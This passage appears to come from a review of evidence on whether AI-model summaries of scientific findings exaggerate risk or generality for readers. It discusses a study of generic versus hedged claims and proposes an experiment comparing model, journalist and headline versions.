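To show that models amplify alarming figures, researchers would have to compare what people believe after reading a model's version with what they would have believed otherwise. None of the experiments above did this. Zhou and Zhang measured severity scores, Pradhan and Goley measured models' estimates, and Peters and Chin-Yee coded the sentences in summaries.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) provides the nearest evidence from readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked 432 people to rate how widely 18 scientific conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to everyone. Each person saw some conclusions as generics ("statins reduce the risk"), some in the past tense and some with a hedge such as "might". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. A model that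 changes "reduced" to "reduces" may therefore lead readers to apply a finding somewhat too widely.

But that conclusion combines two separate experiments. In this one, people read sentences adapted from journal articles, not summaries by a model, and they judged how widely a finding applies, not how large a risk is. The effect on credibility was also tiny and in the opposite direction, with past-tense versions scoring 0.05 points higher. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions and rated generics as even more widely applicable and credible than laypeople did, which may help explain why models write so many of them.

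Alarming wording may not have large effects on readers. Zhou and Zhang cite a large survey experiment in which clickbait headlines did not measurably increase polarisation, distrust or false memories. The experiment did not test whether people overestimated a risk, so it only partly answers the question. Severity scores could also affect readers indirectly, by changing which headlines a platform shows them, and an experiment that gives everyone the same headline would not detect this.

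Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could randomly assign people to read an alarming headline, the full article, a journalist's summary or a model's summary, or to ask a chatbot whether they should worry. Everyone would then estimate how many people in 10,000 the danger affects, and the researchers could compare the groups' log errors. The journalist's summary is an important comparison because people also exaggerate without using a model. People made the black plastic error, and several major news organisations repeated it.
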